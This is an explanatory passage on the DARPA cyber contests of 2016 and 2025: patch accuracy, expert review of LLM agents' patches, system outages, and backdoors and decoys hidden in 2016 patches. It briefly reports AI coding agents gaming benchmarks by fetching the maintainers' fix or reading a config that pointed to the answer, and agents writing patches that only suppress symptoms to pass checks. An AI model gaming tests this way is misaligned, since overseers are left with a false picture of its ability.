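Even if many of the patches worked, the low accuracy would still matter to a maintainer, because anyone who received Theori's output directly would have had to sort through 63 patches to find the 20 that counted.

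### Why Shellphish's 100% is weak evidence

Shellphish's system proved that 28 flaws existed and submitted 11 patches, all of them correct. Unless some patches fixed several flaws, it left more than half of the 28 unrepaired. Team Atlanta's system proved that 43 flaws existed and submitted 31 correct patches.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the perfect score to strict filtering, such as the five minutes of fuzzing after each patch, and to the particular challenges that Shellphish patched. They do not conclude that the system had solved the problem of bad patches. The sample is also small. A system that patched correctly 80% of the time would still get 11 out of 11 about once in twelve attempts.

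It isn't clear that Shellphish's system withheld patches because they might be wrong. It may never have written many of the missing patches, since it spent only $2,900 on language models, and the team's review after the contest listed several faults, including a misconfigured budget for those models. A system that did withhold doubtful patches would be attractive for autonomous remediation, because a missing patch usually does less harm than a bad one.

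### What the contest could count as wrong

Accounts differ on how much human judgment the organizers added to the automatic checks. DARPA's guide describes automated verification followed by analysis and audits after the round. lkmidas writes that the organizers assessed patches manually, using the original proof and all the teams' variants of it. Kim and colleagues say that, because of this manual validation, a patch had to be semantically correct, not just pass the tests.

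It is unclear how often reviewers rejected patches that stopped every proof and passed the tests but damaged the program in some other way.

Since patches that failed the functional tests did not count as inaccurate, most of the 103 wrong patches probably either failed to stop a proof or were replaced by a later patch for the same flaw. Patch accuracy is therefore some evidence of how often the systems failed to fix a flaw, but very little evidence of how often they broke something else.

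### Expert review of patches that had passed every check

Zhang and colleagues' separate experiment with two coding agents comes closer to measuring both. The agents had to patch the 63 planted flaws and received a proof for each. One agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the other was MultiRetrieval, one of the patching agents in Team Atlanta's system. The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in February 2025. They ran each agent three times and combined the results.

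At least two security experts reviewed for correctness each patch that built, stopped the proof of vulnerability and passed the functional tests. A patch is called semantically incorrect if it passes these automatic checks but the experts find it wrong, incomplete or harmful to the program's function.

| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 63 | 63 |
| Patches that passed every automatic check | 53 | 57 |
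| Patches that the experts then rejected | 20 (38%) | 26 (46%) |
| Flaws correctly repaired | 33 | 31 |

MultiRetrieval did better on the automatic checks but repaired fewer flaws correctly. The difference is small, but it shows that ranking patching systems by the share of their patches that pass these checks can put them in the wrong order.

In Kim and colleagues' tests, PatchIsland, Team Atlanta's full patching system, produced passing patches for 84 of 92 planted flaws. If experts rejected those patches at the same rates as they did the two agents' patches, only about 46 to 52 of the flaws would have a correct repair.

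The reviewers included members of Team Atlanta, which had built MultiRetrieval. They had some reason to be lenient with it, but they rejected a larger share of its patches than of Claude Code's, so favoritism is unlikely to explain the results.

Between them, the two agents correctly repaired 36 flaws. Zhang and colleagues describe these as textbook cases, in which the crash report and the nearby code were enough to work out the fix. They include missing checks for length and null pointers, and unsafe settings for reading XML files. A few were backdoors that the organizers had marked with the word "flag", as in hacking games, and the right repair was to delete them. Real flaws are rarely labeled, so these backdoors make the agents look somewhat better than they would on ordinary software.

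Seven Java flaws never received a valid patch from either the agents or the contest systems. Four were infinite loops. The other three were an integer overflow, a text-matching pattern that could take extremely long to evaluate, and a disguised backdoor that crashed the Java runtime itself. Loops and runtime crashes often give an agent little information about where the fault is.

### Whether the contest systems did better than the two agents

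Zhang and colleagues conclude that the contest systems mostly had lower rates of semantically incorrect patches than the two agents. They cite accuracy figures for Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits that correspond to error rates of 16% and 21%, compared with 38% and 46% for the agents. But these rates have different denominators and are based on different standards of correctness.

The agents worked on all 63 planted flaws, while the contest systems mostly wrote patches for flaws they had triggered, which were probably easier to repair on average. No system triggered four of the flaws in PDFBox, for example, so no team patched them. Bad patches for those four could therefore raise only the agents' error rate, since the agents had received proofs for them.

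The experts rejected patches for damage that no test had caught, and it is uncertain whether the contest's reviewers did the same. If they did not, the contest's error rates would look too low. The contest was stricter in other ways, because it tested each patch against proofs from all seven teams and could count a working patch as wrong if a later one had replaced it.

These differences do not all favor the same side, and the published figures do not give their sizes, so the error rates alone do not show that the contest systems wrote better patches.

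Comparing the results flaw by flaw is more informative. Together, the contest systems patched 43 planted flaws, including 16 that neither agent had repaired correctly. For at least eight of those 16, an agent had produced a patch that passed the automatic checks but failed the expert review. The contest systems' extra checks and more varied designs may have helped in those cases. However, this compares the combined results of seven systems with those of two agents, and it relies on the contest's judgment of what was correct. Team Atlanta's winning system alone produced 31 correct patches, the same number as MultiRetrieval, but it also had to find the flaws and keep running for six days.

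### How a passing patch can still be wrong

Zhang and colleagues sort the agents' semantically incorrect patches into five kinds but do not give a similar breakdown for the contest systems' wrong patches.

Some patches suppressed the symptom and left the cause alone. This happened with flaws that made a program run until it timed out, including several in PDFBox. A simplified example (not PDFBox's own code) shows how:

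```java
while (pos < end) {
    int len = data[pos];
    pos = pos + len;
}
```

The loop reads records from a file and uses each record's length to find the next one. If a malformed file gives a length of zero, `pos` never changes and the loop never ends. The right repair would reject a zero length, but the agents commonly capped the number of passes instead, for example at 10,000. The program then stops in time to pass the test, but it cuts off any valid file with more than 10,000 records.

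Agents also tended to treat the symptom when the cause was far from where the program crashed. *Prism* (2026), a paper on another patching agent, reports results that fit this pattern. The agent fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge. It fixed only 13 of the 21 flaws (62%) where the code that needed fixing was missing from the crash report's list of active functions, compared with 64 of the other 71 (90%).

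A second group of patches fixed the path the proof took but left others open. The networking library mongoose combines its source files into one large file for compilation. Markers in the code make crash reports point to the separate files, so the agents repaired those and missed the combined one. In PDFBox, one flaw let a malicious document make the program fetch files or addresses an attacker chose. An agent tightened the settings of the XML parser responsible but missed a critical one.

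Other patches removed the crash but also changed what the program did. The image library libavif had a bug that made it read past the edge of an image while converting colors. The color of a pixel at the edge depends partly on its neighbors, and one patch handled those neighbors incorrectly. The converted image had the wrong colors along its edges, an error that a program checking only for crashes would not detect.

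Commons Compress, a Java library for archives, had a flaw that let a malicious archive write files outside the intended folder. Archives can contain symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. A correct patch would have checked where each link led without changing it. One agent's patch rewrote relative links, such as "the file next to this one", as full addresses, which stop working if someone moves the extracted folder.

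Some patches introduced new bugs. An agent repairing one of the overflows in shadowsocks added an extra `break`, an instruction that leaves a block of code early, which prevented part of the program's encoding logic from running. A patch in systemd caused a program to release the same memory twice. One patch removed a call that released memory, so the program would gradually use more of it. DARPA's example of a banned Superman defense was an extreme version of the same idea.

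Patches for the systemd flaw were wrong in different ways. One leaked memory. In another, an agent cleared the outdated pointer in the code that called a faulty memory function but did not repair the function itself, so any other code that calls it could still fail. The flaw crashed the program only on the second run with the same input, so a check that runs the input just once could accept a patch that changes nothing. At least one contest system repaired the flaw correctly.

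Finally, some repairs required knowledge that was hard to get from the code. One flaw was in Wireshark's support for a protocol that industrial cameras use, and the correct patch depended on how the project manages the standardized memory addresses used to discover such devices. In another case, the agents confused the length stated in a network packet with the length that Wireshark had verified. An attacker can set the stated length to any number, so checking against it offers no protection.

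A model can also understand a flaw and still patch it badly. Team Atlanta's *Vincent, One Puzzle for Our Ensemble Toward High-quality Patches* discusses this problem under the heading "Right Root cause, Wrong Patches". The team was surprised by how well language models could reason about a bug from a crash report, but it still built Vincent to improve the patches.

### Broken functions and unfixed flaws

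Patches fail in two main ways. Some leave the flaw open, so the program is about as vulnerable as before, although its maintainers may now believe it is safe. Others break a function, which harms users who might never have been attacked.

Zhang and colleagues do not classify all 46 rejected patches, so the published data do not show what share failed in each way. As examples, they name ten flaws for which an agent's patch changed the program's behavior and eleven for which a patch suppressed the symptom or fixed the flaw only partly. One flaw, in libavif, is on both lists. These counts cannot serve as rates, but they do suggest that changed behavior was a regular problem. The experts reviewed only patches that had already passed the functional tests, so the tests had missed each of these changes.

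### What later tests add

Newer models are better at stopping crashes, but many of their patches still fail stricter tests. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* reports that Northwestern University researchers tested Claude models on 112 real flaws from 84 open-source projects. For each flaw, the researchers collected the tests that the project's maintainers had added with their own fix.

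The newest of the three generations tested stopped the crash for about 90% of the flaws but passed the maintainers' tests for only about 61%. By this standard, about a third of the patches that stopped the crash were wrong. That is close to the rejection rates in the expert review, but the two are not directly comparable. The patches that the experts rejected had already stopped the crash and passed functional tests, and the experts could object to things that no maintainer had written a test for.

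Two patches for the same flaw in PHP, a language for building websites, both stopped the crash and passed PHP's existing tests. One corrected the logic in the same way as the maintainers' fix. The other raised an error whenever the input looked unusual, which also broke calls that PHP is supposed to accept. Only the maintainers' new test distinguished the two patches. The contest's organizers could write additional tests of this kind, but a system patching a newly discovered flaw has none, because the maintainers have not fixed the flaw yet.

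The Northwestern team also caught agents finding the answer instead of working it out:

- An agent with web search fetched the maintainers' fix within its first four actions.
- An agent with access to the project's full history found an earlier, related fix and reproduced it almost line for line.
- In an earlier version of the test, an agent read a configuration file that pointed to the correct patch.

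A programmer might reasonably search a project's history, and doing so would help in practice when a similar fix exists. But if an agent does this during a test, the test is a poor measure of how well the agent would handle a flaw that nobody has fixed before.

Other problems with the setup made agents look worse than they were. One agent wrote a correct fix, but the benchmark counted it as a failure because a test the agent added clashed with the maintainers' test file. Telling the model how to build and test the code raised its success rate on C and C++ flaws by 20 percentage points. The contest systems had standard tools for building each project but not always for running its tests, so any difference from later results may be partly due to the instructions rather than the model.

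Two other 2026 papers show how much a single model's result can depend on the choice of test. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working through the company's coding tool Codex with a budget of at most $5 per task, passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench, an existing collection of flaws in C and C++. *PatchBench* gives two reasons to doubt this score. The flaws and their fixes were already public, so the model may have remembered the answers, and SEC-bench tested each patch against only one crashing input.

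In *SecProbe* (2026), the same model passed about 25% to 26% of attempts at 353 tasks under strict checks, and the best model, GLM-5.3, passed 28%. The agents had to find the vulnerabilities as well as repair them, and a strict pass required a complete repair. Many attempts partly succeeded, and the agents raised the software's average score from 44.5 out of 100 to between 51 and 76, depending on the model and the tool around it. The 97% figure comes from patching a known crash under a lenient check, while the 26% figure also counts failures to find the vulnerability, so neither is the model's general success rate at patching.

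1Password's Off-By-1 Labs found a similarly low rate, with 26% of 6,080 attempts on six flaws judged correct. With so few flaws, a different selection could give a very different rate. Counting each attempt also gives lower figures than the method used by Zhang and colleagues, who counted a flaw as repaired if an agent fixed it at least once in three runs. The rate per attempt is more relevant to a machine that installs its first passing patch without review.

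Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) is the closest repeat of the expert-review experiment. The team tested ten combinations of four agent frameworks and five newer models on 63 crashes from the contest's final. Each agent received the code, an input that caused the crash and the crash log, so the test did not cover finding the flaw. Zhang and colleagues cite the paper among works that show "striking performance" in finding and repairing bugs. But the results may partly reflect memorization, because the organizers began to publish the challenges after the final, and models trained since then may have seen both the flaws and their fixes.

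## Which decisions the machines made, and how they coped with faults

Both contests barred people from touching the systems during play, so the results show that the systems could run unattended, but not that they used any judgment of their own. If a programmer writes a rule in July that tells a system to patch every program once, the programmer has made that decision, even though nobody has to intervene when the system follows the rule in August.

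Shellphish's own account shows that, in the 2016 final, its system made its most important decisions by following rules the team had fixed beforehand. Some coverage obscured this. The trade site TechBeacon suggested that the machines might be able to strategize, and reported that Shellphish's members, short of time for testing, had let their system make its own decisions.

### Who made each decision

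A repair involves at least six decisions. In the table below, "organizers" means the contest organizers made the decision for every team, "designers" means a team wrote a rule before play, and "system" means the answer came from a test or a language model during play.

| Decision | 2016 final | 2025 final |
|---|---|---|
| Which software to examine | Organizers chose the programs; designers' rules divided computing time among them | Organizers chose the projects; in most systems, models chose which code to study |
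| What counts as a flaw | Organizers, by defining a successful attack | Organizers, by defining a valid proof; in five systems, models also listed suspected flaws |
| Whether to patch | Designers: always in Mechanical Phish, depending on the threat in Mayhem | Designers: when the system had a proof, and in three systems sometimes without one |
| Which patch to use | Designers ranked the methods in Mechanical Phish; the system compared candidates by testing them in Mayhem | System: models wrote the patches, and fixed checks (plus a model's opinion in three systems) accepted or rejected them |
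| When to submit | Designers | Designers |
| When to withdraw | Designers: Mechanical Phish withdrew a patch if its measured performance fell too low | Designers: rules for replacing an earlier patch, with no live service to restore |

The contests differed most in how the systems produced patches. In 2016, a system could only make the kinds of changes to a program that people had designed, while in 2025 a model could write a repair that none of the system's designers had thought of. But in both finals, the designers mostly decided in advance when their system would submit a patch.

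Many of the preset rules used evidence from the contest. Mechanical Phish's scheduler gave each job a priority, according to Phrack. It ranked work on an unreliable crash low, for example, and stopped low-priority jobs when more urgent ones arrived. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, Brumley (2018) says his team built Mayhem to move computing power toward programs in which it kept finding bugs, because nobody knew beforehand whether DARPA would supply ten programs or a thousand. The systems chose which programs to work on using criteria that people had set.

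### How Mayhem and Mechanical Phish decided whether to patch

Mayhem used what IEEE Spectrum's *Mayhem, the Machine That Finds Software Vulnerabilities, Then Patches Them* calls an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists. Its builders' accounts suggest the following sequence:

1. When a program arrived, Mayhem generated tests that recorded how it normally behaved.
2. It built several patched versions. One had general hardening, and others added a check at the site of a flaw that Mayhem had found.
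3. It ran the tests on each version to measure lost functions and lost speed.
4. It estimated whether rivals were attacking the program or soon would be.
5. It installed a patch if the protection seemed worth the cost.

Mayhem estimated the threat from indirect clues, two of which team captain Alex Rebert describes in ForAllSecure's podcast episode *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*. If Mayhem found a bug within seconds, rivals would probably find it too. The organizers also told each team when its own programs crashed, which showed that someone had found a bug but not that they could exploit it.

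The estimate mattered because of the scoring rules. An unpatched program earned 200 points in a round without a successful attack and 100 in a round with one. Suppose a patch stops the attack but lowers availability to 0.9, so the program earns 180. Even without counting the round of downtime, the patch is worth installing only if the chance of a successful attack in a round is above 20%. At an availability of 0.95, the threshold is 10%. According to Brumley, once overhead reached 5%, it might be better to keep running the original program unless someone seemed to be attacking it.

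Mayhem followed rules that allowed more break-ins in exchange for higher availability. Phrack counted 54 program-rounds (one program in one round) in which rivals broke into Mayhem's programs during the first 49 rounds, compared with 29 for Mechanical Phish and 27 for Xandra. Mayhem still led both by more than 9,000 points after those rounds. Its attacks contributed to that lead, so the scores do not show how good its patching decisions were. ForAllSecure has not published a comparison of Mayhem's threat estimates with the attacks that followed.

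TechBeacon's claim that only Mayhem could weigh the risks of patching is doubtful. Rivals broke into more of Xandra's programs than Mechanical Phish's, but for fewer rounds in total, counting each program separately. According to the Phrack article, this suggests that Xandra detected attacks and patched in response.

Shellphish considered four policies for Mechanical Phish:

- Never patch. This avoided all downtime and all damage from patches.
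- Patch when a rival breaks in. The team thought this would be best but could not find a reliable way to detect a break-in. A crash did not necessarily mean a successful attack, and replaying recorded traffic was difficult because the programs behaved in complicated ways.
- Patch after attacking. A rival could copy an attack from its network traffic and send it back, so Mechanical Phish would protect its own copy once it had used an attack.
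- Always patch. This made sense if rivals would break into most programs anyway.

Shellphish chose to always patch because it expected successful attacks on about 70% of the programs. That was roughly the share that entrants had crashed in the qualifier, and it matched the team's own results on DARPA's practice programs. The actual share was 24%. The policy would have made sense if the estimate had been right, because each patch took the program offline for one round, while an unpatched program could lose 100 points in every round that a rival broke in, and Mechanical Phish could not reliably tell when that was happening.

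Mechanical Phish installed its best available patch in a program's second round. If it had an attack ready, it waited one more round to patch so that it could use the attack first. If the organizers' measurements then fell below a threshold, it restored the original program and never patched it again.

The rule did not let the system lower the 70% estimate during the contest. Shellphish later calculated that patching after attacking would have earned it 271,506 points, narrowly beating Mayhem's 270,042. This assumes the other teams would have behaved the same way, but it suggests that the designers' wrong assumption lost them more points than any weakness in the patches.

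The withdrawal rule also failed in a situation the team had not foreseen. After round 39, the measured performance of all Mechanical Phish's patched programs dropped together. The system treated each drop as the result of a separate bad patch and withdrew all the patches. A person would probably have suspected a common cause, since patches that had worked for many rounds were unlikely to fail at the same time.

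### Who decided to submit a patch in 2025

Trail of Bits and Theori took nearly opposite approaches to language models. According to Zhang and colleagues, Trail of Bits divided the work into fixed steps and used models only where conventional tools fell short. Theori wrote its own software library to give agents as much autonomy as possible, and organized its whole system around a list of suspected flaws. The agents used this list to find proofs, write patches, judge warnings from other tools and group the results.

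The difference mostly disappeared once a patch was ready. Trail of Bits' system submitted as soon as it had calculated the smallest set of patches that would stop all its proofs. Team Atlanta's system also submitted without a timed delay. Theori's system held a patch without a proof for at least 45 minutes, and released it only if enough of its earlier patches with proofs had succeeded. The other four systems used timing rules. Shellphish's waited at least 60 minutes, and 42-b3yond-6ug's recalculated its set of patches every hour. Fuzzing Brain's held patches without proofs until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse's did so until 30 minutes before the deadline.

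Theori's rule came closest to a system assessing its own reliability, because its outcome depended on how well the system was doing in the contest, but the engineers had decided which results to use and how good they had to be. The rule also did not prevent the bursts of wrong patches that gave Theori the largest loss of points to the accuracy penalty. A person who saw the system submit one patch after another for the same challenge would probably have stopped it and looked for the cause.

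Some teams let a model make the final decision about warnings from other analysis tools. The organizers sent 13 of these warnings, eight of which described real flaws. 42-b3yond-6ug and Shellphish both relied mainly on a model's verdict, and got ten and nine right, respectively. Calling every warning genuine would have got eight right, so the models added little.

Team Atlanta used a fixed rule that accepted a warning only if it matched a flaw the system had already proved. The rule could never reject a false warning, and it wrongly accepted two. Thirteen cases are too few to show which method is better, but they give no reason to think the models' judgment was much more reliable than a simple rule.

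### How Mayhem stalled and still won

Mayhem's team first noticed the fault when they saw in the network traffic record that their system had sent nothing for a whole round. They had programmed Mayhem to send something every round, even when it had no working attack, so the lack of traffic meant that something had gone wrong. Mayhem sent nothing in the next rounds either. The team's only other information was the machines' power use and temperature, which showed that Mayhem was still computing.

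The team asked the organizers to reboot the system, expecting it to then reconnect by itself, but the organizers refused. Mike Walker, DARPA's program manager, said the contest required full autonomy and "sometimes that means autonomous systems fail." He said the rules allowed a recovery only if the hardware or the contest's own software had failed. The organizers had paused the game to check and found that neither had.

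Officials told the team that Mayhem was sending updates for rounds that had already ended, so the organizers' server rejected them. The team never established the cause. One theory is that a disk failed in the main database machine and slowed everything down. Another is that an unknown problem built up over time, which the developers had missed because they had never run a practice game that long.

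A small slowdown would be enough to cause this. If processing the data from one round takes 10% longer than the round itself, the system is two rounds behind after about 22 rounds. It still runs, but it falls further behind for as long as play continues, and its answers arrive too late to use.

Accounts differ on when Mayhem stopped working. IEEE Spectrum puts the crash after round 40, while Phrack dates Mayhem's last successful attack to round 49. The scores suggest an earlier decline, since Mayhem never outscored the do-nothing baseline after round 37. If a growing backlog was the cause, Mayhem may have failed gradually.

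Mayhem won because of its early lead. It was 8,829 points ahead of Xandra after round 37 and finished 8,006 ahead, even though it did almost nothing in the last 58 rounds while Xandra kept attacking and patching. Rebert says rivals launched fewer successful attacks in this period, which made leaving programs unpatched a good strategy.

TechBeacon suggested that Mayhem might have deliberately stopped acting because patching had become too risky. This contradicts the accounts of Mayhem's builders and Walker. It also doesn't explain why Mayhem stopped attacking, since attacks caused no downtime and could only add points. The mistake is understandable because a stalled system would have scored nearly the same as one that wisely held back.

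Late in the contest, Mayhem seemed to recover, which its builders attribute to luck. They think the system was still about ten rounds behind, but one program stayed in play long enough for an old submission to count. The apparent recovery did not visibly improve Mayhem's score.

The stall did little harm to Mayhem's score, but it would matter more on a real server. Phrack counts 106 cases after the first 49 rounds in which rivals broke into one of Mayhem's programs during a round, about twice as many as in those first 49 rounds, and Mayhem did not respond.

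### The outages of 2025

In 2025, Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability explains most of the gap between the teams. They report technical faults in six of the seven systems, although some of the causes are only their best guess:

| Team | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Failed silently on Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files | Apparently no results for a project with seven planted flaws |
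| Trail of Bits | Probably ran out of disk space on Wireshark | Score leveled off after the third of seven phases |
| Theori | Probably the same, perhaps made worse by unfinished work from an earlier challenge | Score leveled off after the fourth phase |
| Shellphish | Several, including a wrongly set budget for language models | Unknown loss |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | A bug in the code that submitted patches | Lost most of its patch points |
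| Lacrosse | The main scheduling machine ran out of memory | Stopped working for the rest of the contest |

Wireshark was an unusually large project, with 47 harnesses. Each took about 20.9 gigabytes once compiled, so the full set needed about 1 terabyte of disk space. A system that compiled them all and kept the results could fill its disk and crash. An engineer watching the disk fill up could have deleted old files or compiled a few harnesses at a time.

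Each team had a cloud budget of $85,000. Trail of Bits spent $18,500 and Theori spent $20,300, compared with $73,900 for Team Atlanta. The first two teams' low spending is consistent with their systems stopping early, but they may also have built systems that needed less computing power.

Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks appeared in the third phase or later, and plain fuzzing could find most of their planted flaws, so systems that stopped early missed some of the easiest points in the contest. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably ran only plain fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three.

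That estimate may overrate simple methods, which had an easier task in the laboratory than a complete system had in the contest. But the difficulty of running a complete system is also the researchers' point, since the finalists had comparable tools and often could not keep them running.

42-b3yond-6ug is the clearest example of how much one fault could matter. Its system came second in vulnerability discovery but earned only 14.2 points for patches, compared with Team Atlanta's 171.0. The team attributes most of the loss to a bug in its submission code. Very few of its patches reached the organizers, so the score is little evidence of how well its patching agents worked.

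A few projects also departed from the OSS-Fuzz conventions that most followed, which kept some systems from starting work properly. The image library libavif used a testing tool that started the fuzzer in its own way, and PDFBox came with its own copy of a Java fuzzer, which replaced the one that the contest systems had installed.

In 2025, teams could find such problems in advance through three unscored rehearsals, which used similar challenges under similar conditions. In 2016, practice sessions with DARPA's test server usually lasted about 30 minutes, or five rounds, and Phrack reports signs of overload in several systems during the final. The longer rehearsals in 2025 probably removed many faults, but most of the systems still weren't reliable.

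### Why many of the causes remain uncertain

The organizers and teams kept too few records to explain many of these failures. In 2016, Mayhem's developers saw little reason to save detailed logs because the contest would happen only once and they could not fix anything during play. In 2025, each team chose which telemetry (automatic reports on what its system was doing) to send to the organizers, who had not designed the telemetry for reconstructing decisions afterwards.

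A patch may therefore be missing because the system could not write one, because a rule held it back, or because the machine responsible stopped. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot distinguish these cases from the scores, and the logs are often inconclusive. Even their explanation of why Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems halted is a hypothesis based on timing and on the size of Wireshark.

The claim that stability explains most of the score gap is plausible but still a judgment. It is plausible because scores clearly plateaued and the later challenges included many easy flaws. Zhang and colleagues could see when each team stopped earning points, but nobody can measure what a stopped system would have earned if it had continued. They give no percentage for how much of the gap was due to outages.

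They recommend that future contests record intermediate results, the steps behind each decision and the state of the machines. They also suggest that organizers enter a simple system of their own as a known reference for comparison. Outside a contest, such records would help an owner whose system leaves a flaw unrepaired for a week find out whether it rejected a patch as unsafe or stopped working.

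Andrew Carney, who ran the 2025 contest for DARPA, argues in a podcast episode, DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), that the scoreboard reflects how the teams performed but not what their systems can do. This is fair for comparing methods of finding and fixing flaws. It is less reassuring for autonomous remediation, because an owner also needs the system to keep running without help.

### Whether any system repaired itself

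Several systems could recover from faults their designers had expected. Mechanical Phish, the best-documented example, ran on 64 machines, and its builders designed almost every component to store no data. If a critical component crashed, the system automatically started a new copy, on another machine if necessary. The database had to keep data, so the team ran five copies on different machines and added a monitor that would promote a backup if the main copy failed.

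These measures protected the system against a component that stopped, but not against one that kept running and did the wrong thing. Phrack lists several such faults from the final:

- Someone had left a check in the code that made one of the attack tools refuse any challenge consisting of several programs.
- The system tried to download all recorded network traffic every minute. The volume soon exceeded its time limits, so it analyzed traffic only from the first 15 rounds.
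- Two components fell out of step, and the system submitted different patches for the same program in different rounds, causing extra downtime.

In each case the component was still running, so there was nothing for the automatic restart to fix. Similarly, Team Atlanta's system kept sending a heartbeat, a regular signal that it was running, but did no visible work on Apache POI. In both contests, monitoring showed whether a component was running, but often not whether it was doing useful work.

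Redundancy helped more. When one of Team Atlanta's patching agents could not start a tool, the others made up for it, though they did not fix the broken agent. The designers had expected some agents to fail and had supplied others.

People diagnosed and repaired faults in these systems, but only before play began. A few days before the 2016 final, Shellphish discovered that its system could not start new jobs fast enough, and the team added workarounds. In DARPA's podcast, Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, describes finding a serious fault six hours before the 2025 deadline, after which nobody could change the system. The fault involved a single line of code, and the team worked from 5 a.m. to fix it.

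Neither Phrack's account of the 2016 contest nor Zhang and colleagues' study of the 2025 contest describes a system that found the cause of a fault in its own software and repaired it. Mayhem began working again late in the 2016 contest, but this doesn't count as a repair because its builders think it was still running slowly.

The 2025 systems had agents that could read error messages, change code and test the result. In principle, a similar agent could have detected and corrected problems such as PDFBox replacing a fuzzer or a disk running out of space. Zhang and colleagues say that no team had tried using language models to make its system more robust in this general way. So although the systems did not repair themselves, the contest did not test whether language models could have done it.

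An agent able to change the system's code could also make things worse. Mechanical Phish's rule for withdrawing patches was a simple form of automatic recovery, and it removed every patch at once in response to what its builders believe was a measurement problem. The agent would need a reliable way to check that its repair had worked, beyond testing whether the system was still running.

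## Attacks on the defending systems, and pursuit of the score

Patch accuracy measures how often a system's repairs are right when nobody is trying to interfere. It doesn't account for the risk that an opponent may attack the repair system itself, or that a system may pass its checks without making the software safer. The 2016 final is the better source on attacks because its systems played against each other and some teams built their patches with rivals in mind.

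### Back doors and decoys in the 2016 patches

In the 2016 final, rival teams could inspect each patched program before it ran. The organizers hoped this would expose bad patches, but it also gave teams a reason to hide things in their patches.

Shellphish put a back door, a hidden way in, into every patch that Mechanical Phish fielded. A rival could copy a patch and run it as its own, and Shellphish wanted to be able to attack any rival that did. According to Phrack, the back door worked like this:

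1. Mechanical Phish would send the copied program a particular four-byte sequence.
2. The program would reply with one of 524,288 possible puzzles.
3. Mechanical Phish would send back a number that produced the required result when the program put it through a standard scrambling function.
4. Mechanical Phish could then exploit the program.

In practice, only Shellphish's own system could use the back door, because Shellphish could calculate all the answers in advance. Other teams would have to find an answer by trial and error, which takes about four billion attempts on average, and the rules limited each attack to ten seconds.

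Price and colleagues learned from interviews that several teams had hidden back doors in their patches. The organizers had expected this, because some entrants had worried that rivals would reuse their work. No team ran a rival's backdoored program during the final, so the back doors were never used.

A patch with a back door could still earn full marks if it kept the program's functions and blocked rivals' attacks, because the scoring included no test for hidden access. On a real server, a similar patch would protect the owner from other attackers but leave the patch's author a way in.

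Shellphish also made its patches hard to analyze. Analysts often run an unfamiliar program in an emulator, software that imitates a processor and lets them watch each step. Some of the code Shellphish added made the emulator QEMU hang forever by triggering a previously unknown bug. Other code rewrote itself as it ran or created huge numbers of possible paths, to overwhelm symbolic execution. The code aimed at QEMU also broke parts of the organizers' live display of the contest, so it obstructed people who had a legitimate reason to watch.

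Some patches contained decoys. Shellphish added a fake back door that seemed to let an attacker choose the next instruction, but the program scrambled the attacker's values with a random number before using them. Price and colleagues describe another team's decoy, a simple buffer overflow that was easy to find and exploit in common analysis tools. The contest hardware handled one processor instruction differently from those tools, so the program never reached the flaw during play, and several rivals wasted attacks on it.

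These tricks make the inspection rule weaker evidence about patch quality. Shellphish considered it too "dangerous" to run its heavier analysis tools on rivals' patches, and knew of no team that had done so. The attacks on the decoy suggest that some systems did at least some lighter analysis. The organizers saw nobody exploit a flaw that a rival had accidentally introduced, but that may be because few systems looked closely.

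### Attacks that served the score

One team's attacks first leaked the secret data that earned points, then put a rival's service into an endless loop. The loop used up processor time on the rival's machine and could slow its other services, which would lower their availability scores.

The organizers had tried to prevent this kind of disruption by allowing each system only ten attacks per round against each of a rival's services, but an endless loop needed only one successful attack. Price and colleagues did not measure whether the loops lowered anyone's score. They think the tactic had merit, because at least two teams had badly slowed their own services with faulty patches.

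The loops would also have been hard to diagnose, because the services that slowed down were not necessarily the ones under attack. Mechanical Phish, for example, withdrew a patch when its measured performance fell too low, so a rival that slowed the whole machine could have made it withdraw good patches.

Failed attacks carried no penalty, so a few teams launched generic ones whenever they had no working attack for a program. One team's system guessed at the secret data, and one guess was right. That guess counted as proof of a flaw, although the system had not found one. At least twice, the same system replaced a working attack with a generic one that failed.

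People designed these moves, and the machines carried them out. Shellphish's members invented the back door and wrote the code that inserted it, and Mechanical Phish had no control over whether it was used.

One exchange between two systems looked more like independent strategy. Jordan Wiens, who helped analyze the contest data, describes it in the mailing-list thread *DARPA CGC Recap*:

1. The attacking system exploited a buffer overflow with code that disguised the address of the secret data.
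2. The defending system patched the program as quickly as the rules allowed. The patch stopped the processor from running code in the part of memory that the attack used.
3. The attacker switched to a method that strings together pieces of the program's own code. This got around the patch but exposed the address in the network traffic.
4. The defender installed a network filter that blocked the start of that address, and the attack stopped working.

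Wiens estimates that all this took less time than very good human attackers would have needed to make their first successful attack. But the patch was part of a standard set of protections that the defending team applied to some programs, so the exchange is better evidence of speed than of strategy. Wiens could not tell why the systems made these moves. Some of the teams he spoke to could not explain their own systems' behavior either, because they had kept too few logs or could not tell which component had started an action.

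### How the organizers isolated the game and checked submissions

The organizers also had to protect the contest itself, because nearly $7 million was at stake and many entrants were experts at breaking into systems. Michael Thompson and Timothy Vidas, who worked on the contest, describe the precautions in their Forensic Focus talk.

The machines stood on a raised stage so that no hidden network cables could run to them. A robot carried data out on optical discs and carried nothing back in. The organizers could not take phones in or out of the isolated area during the event.

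The competing systems had no direct connection to each other. Each sent its moves to the organizers' server and received the results and a one-way copy of its own network traffic.

The organizers wanted the game to be exactly repeatable but impossible to predict, so instead of true randomness they used a pseudorandom number generator whose seed combined contributions from DARPA and every team. They also froze the version of the operating system kernel months in advance, in case someone tried to slip a weakness into a later update, and went without security updates in the meantime.

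The organizers built a simulated copy of the contest on 32 servers and ran the teams' attacks, patches and filters in it during the game. They watched the operating system for signs of a break-in, such as a program changing its own privileges or running code that had no reason to run, and found no attempt to subvert the contest.

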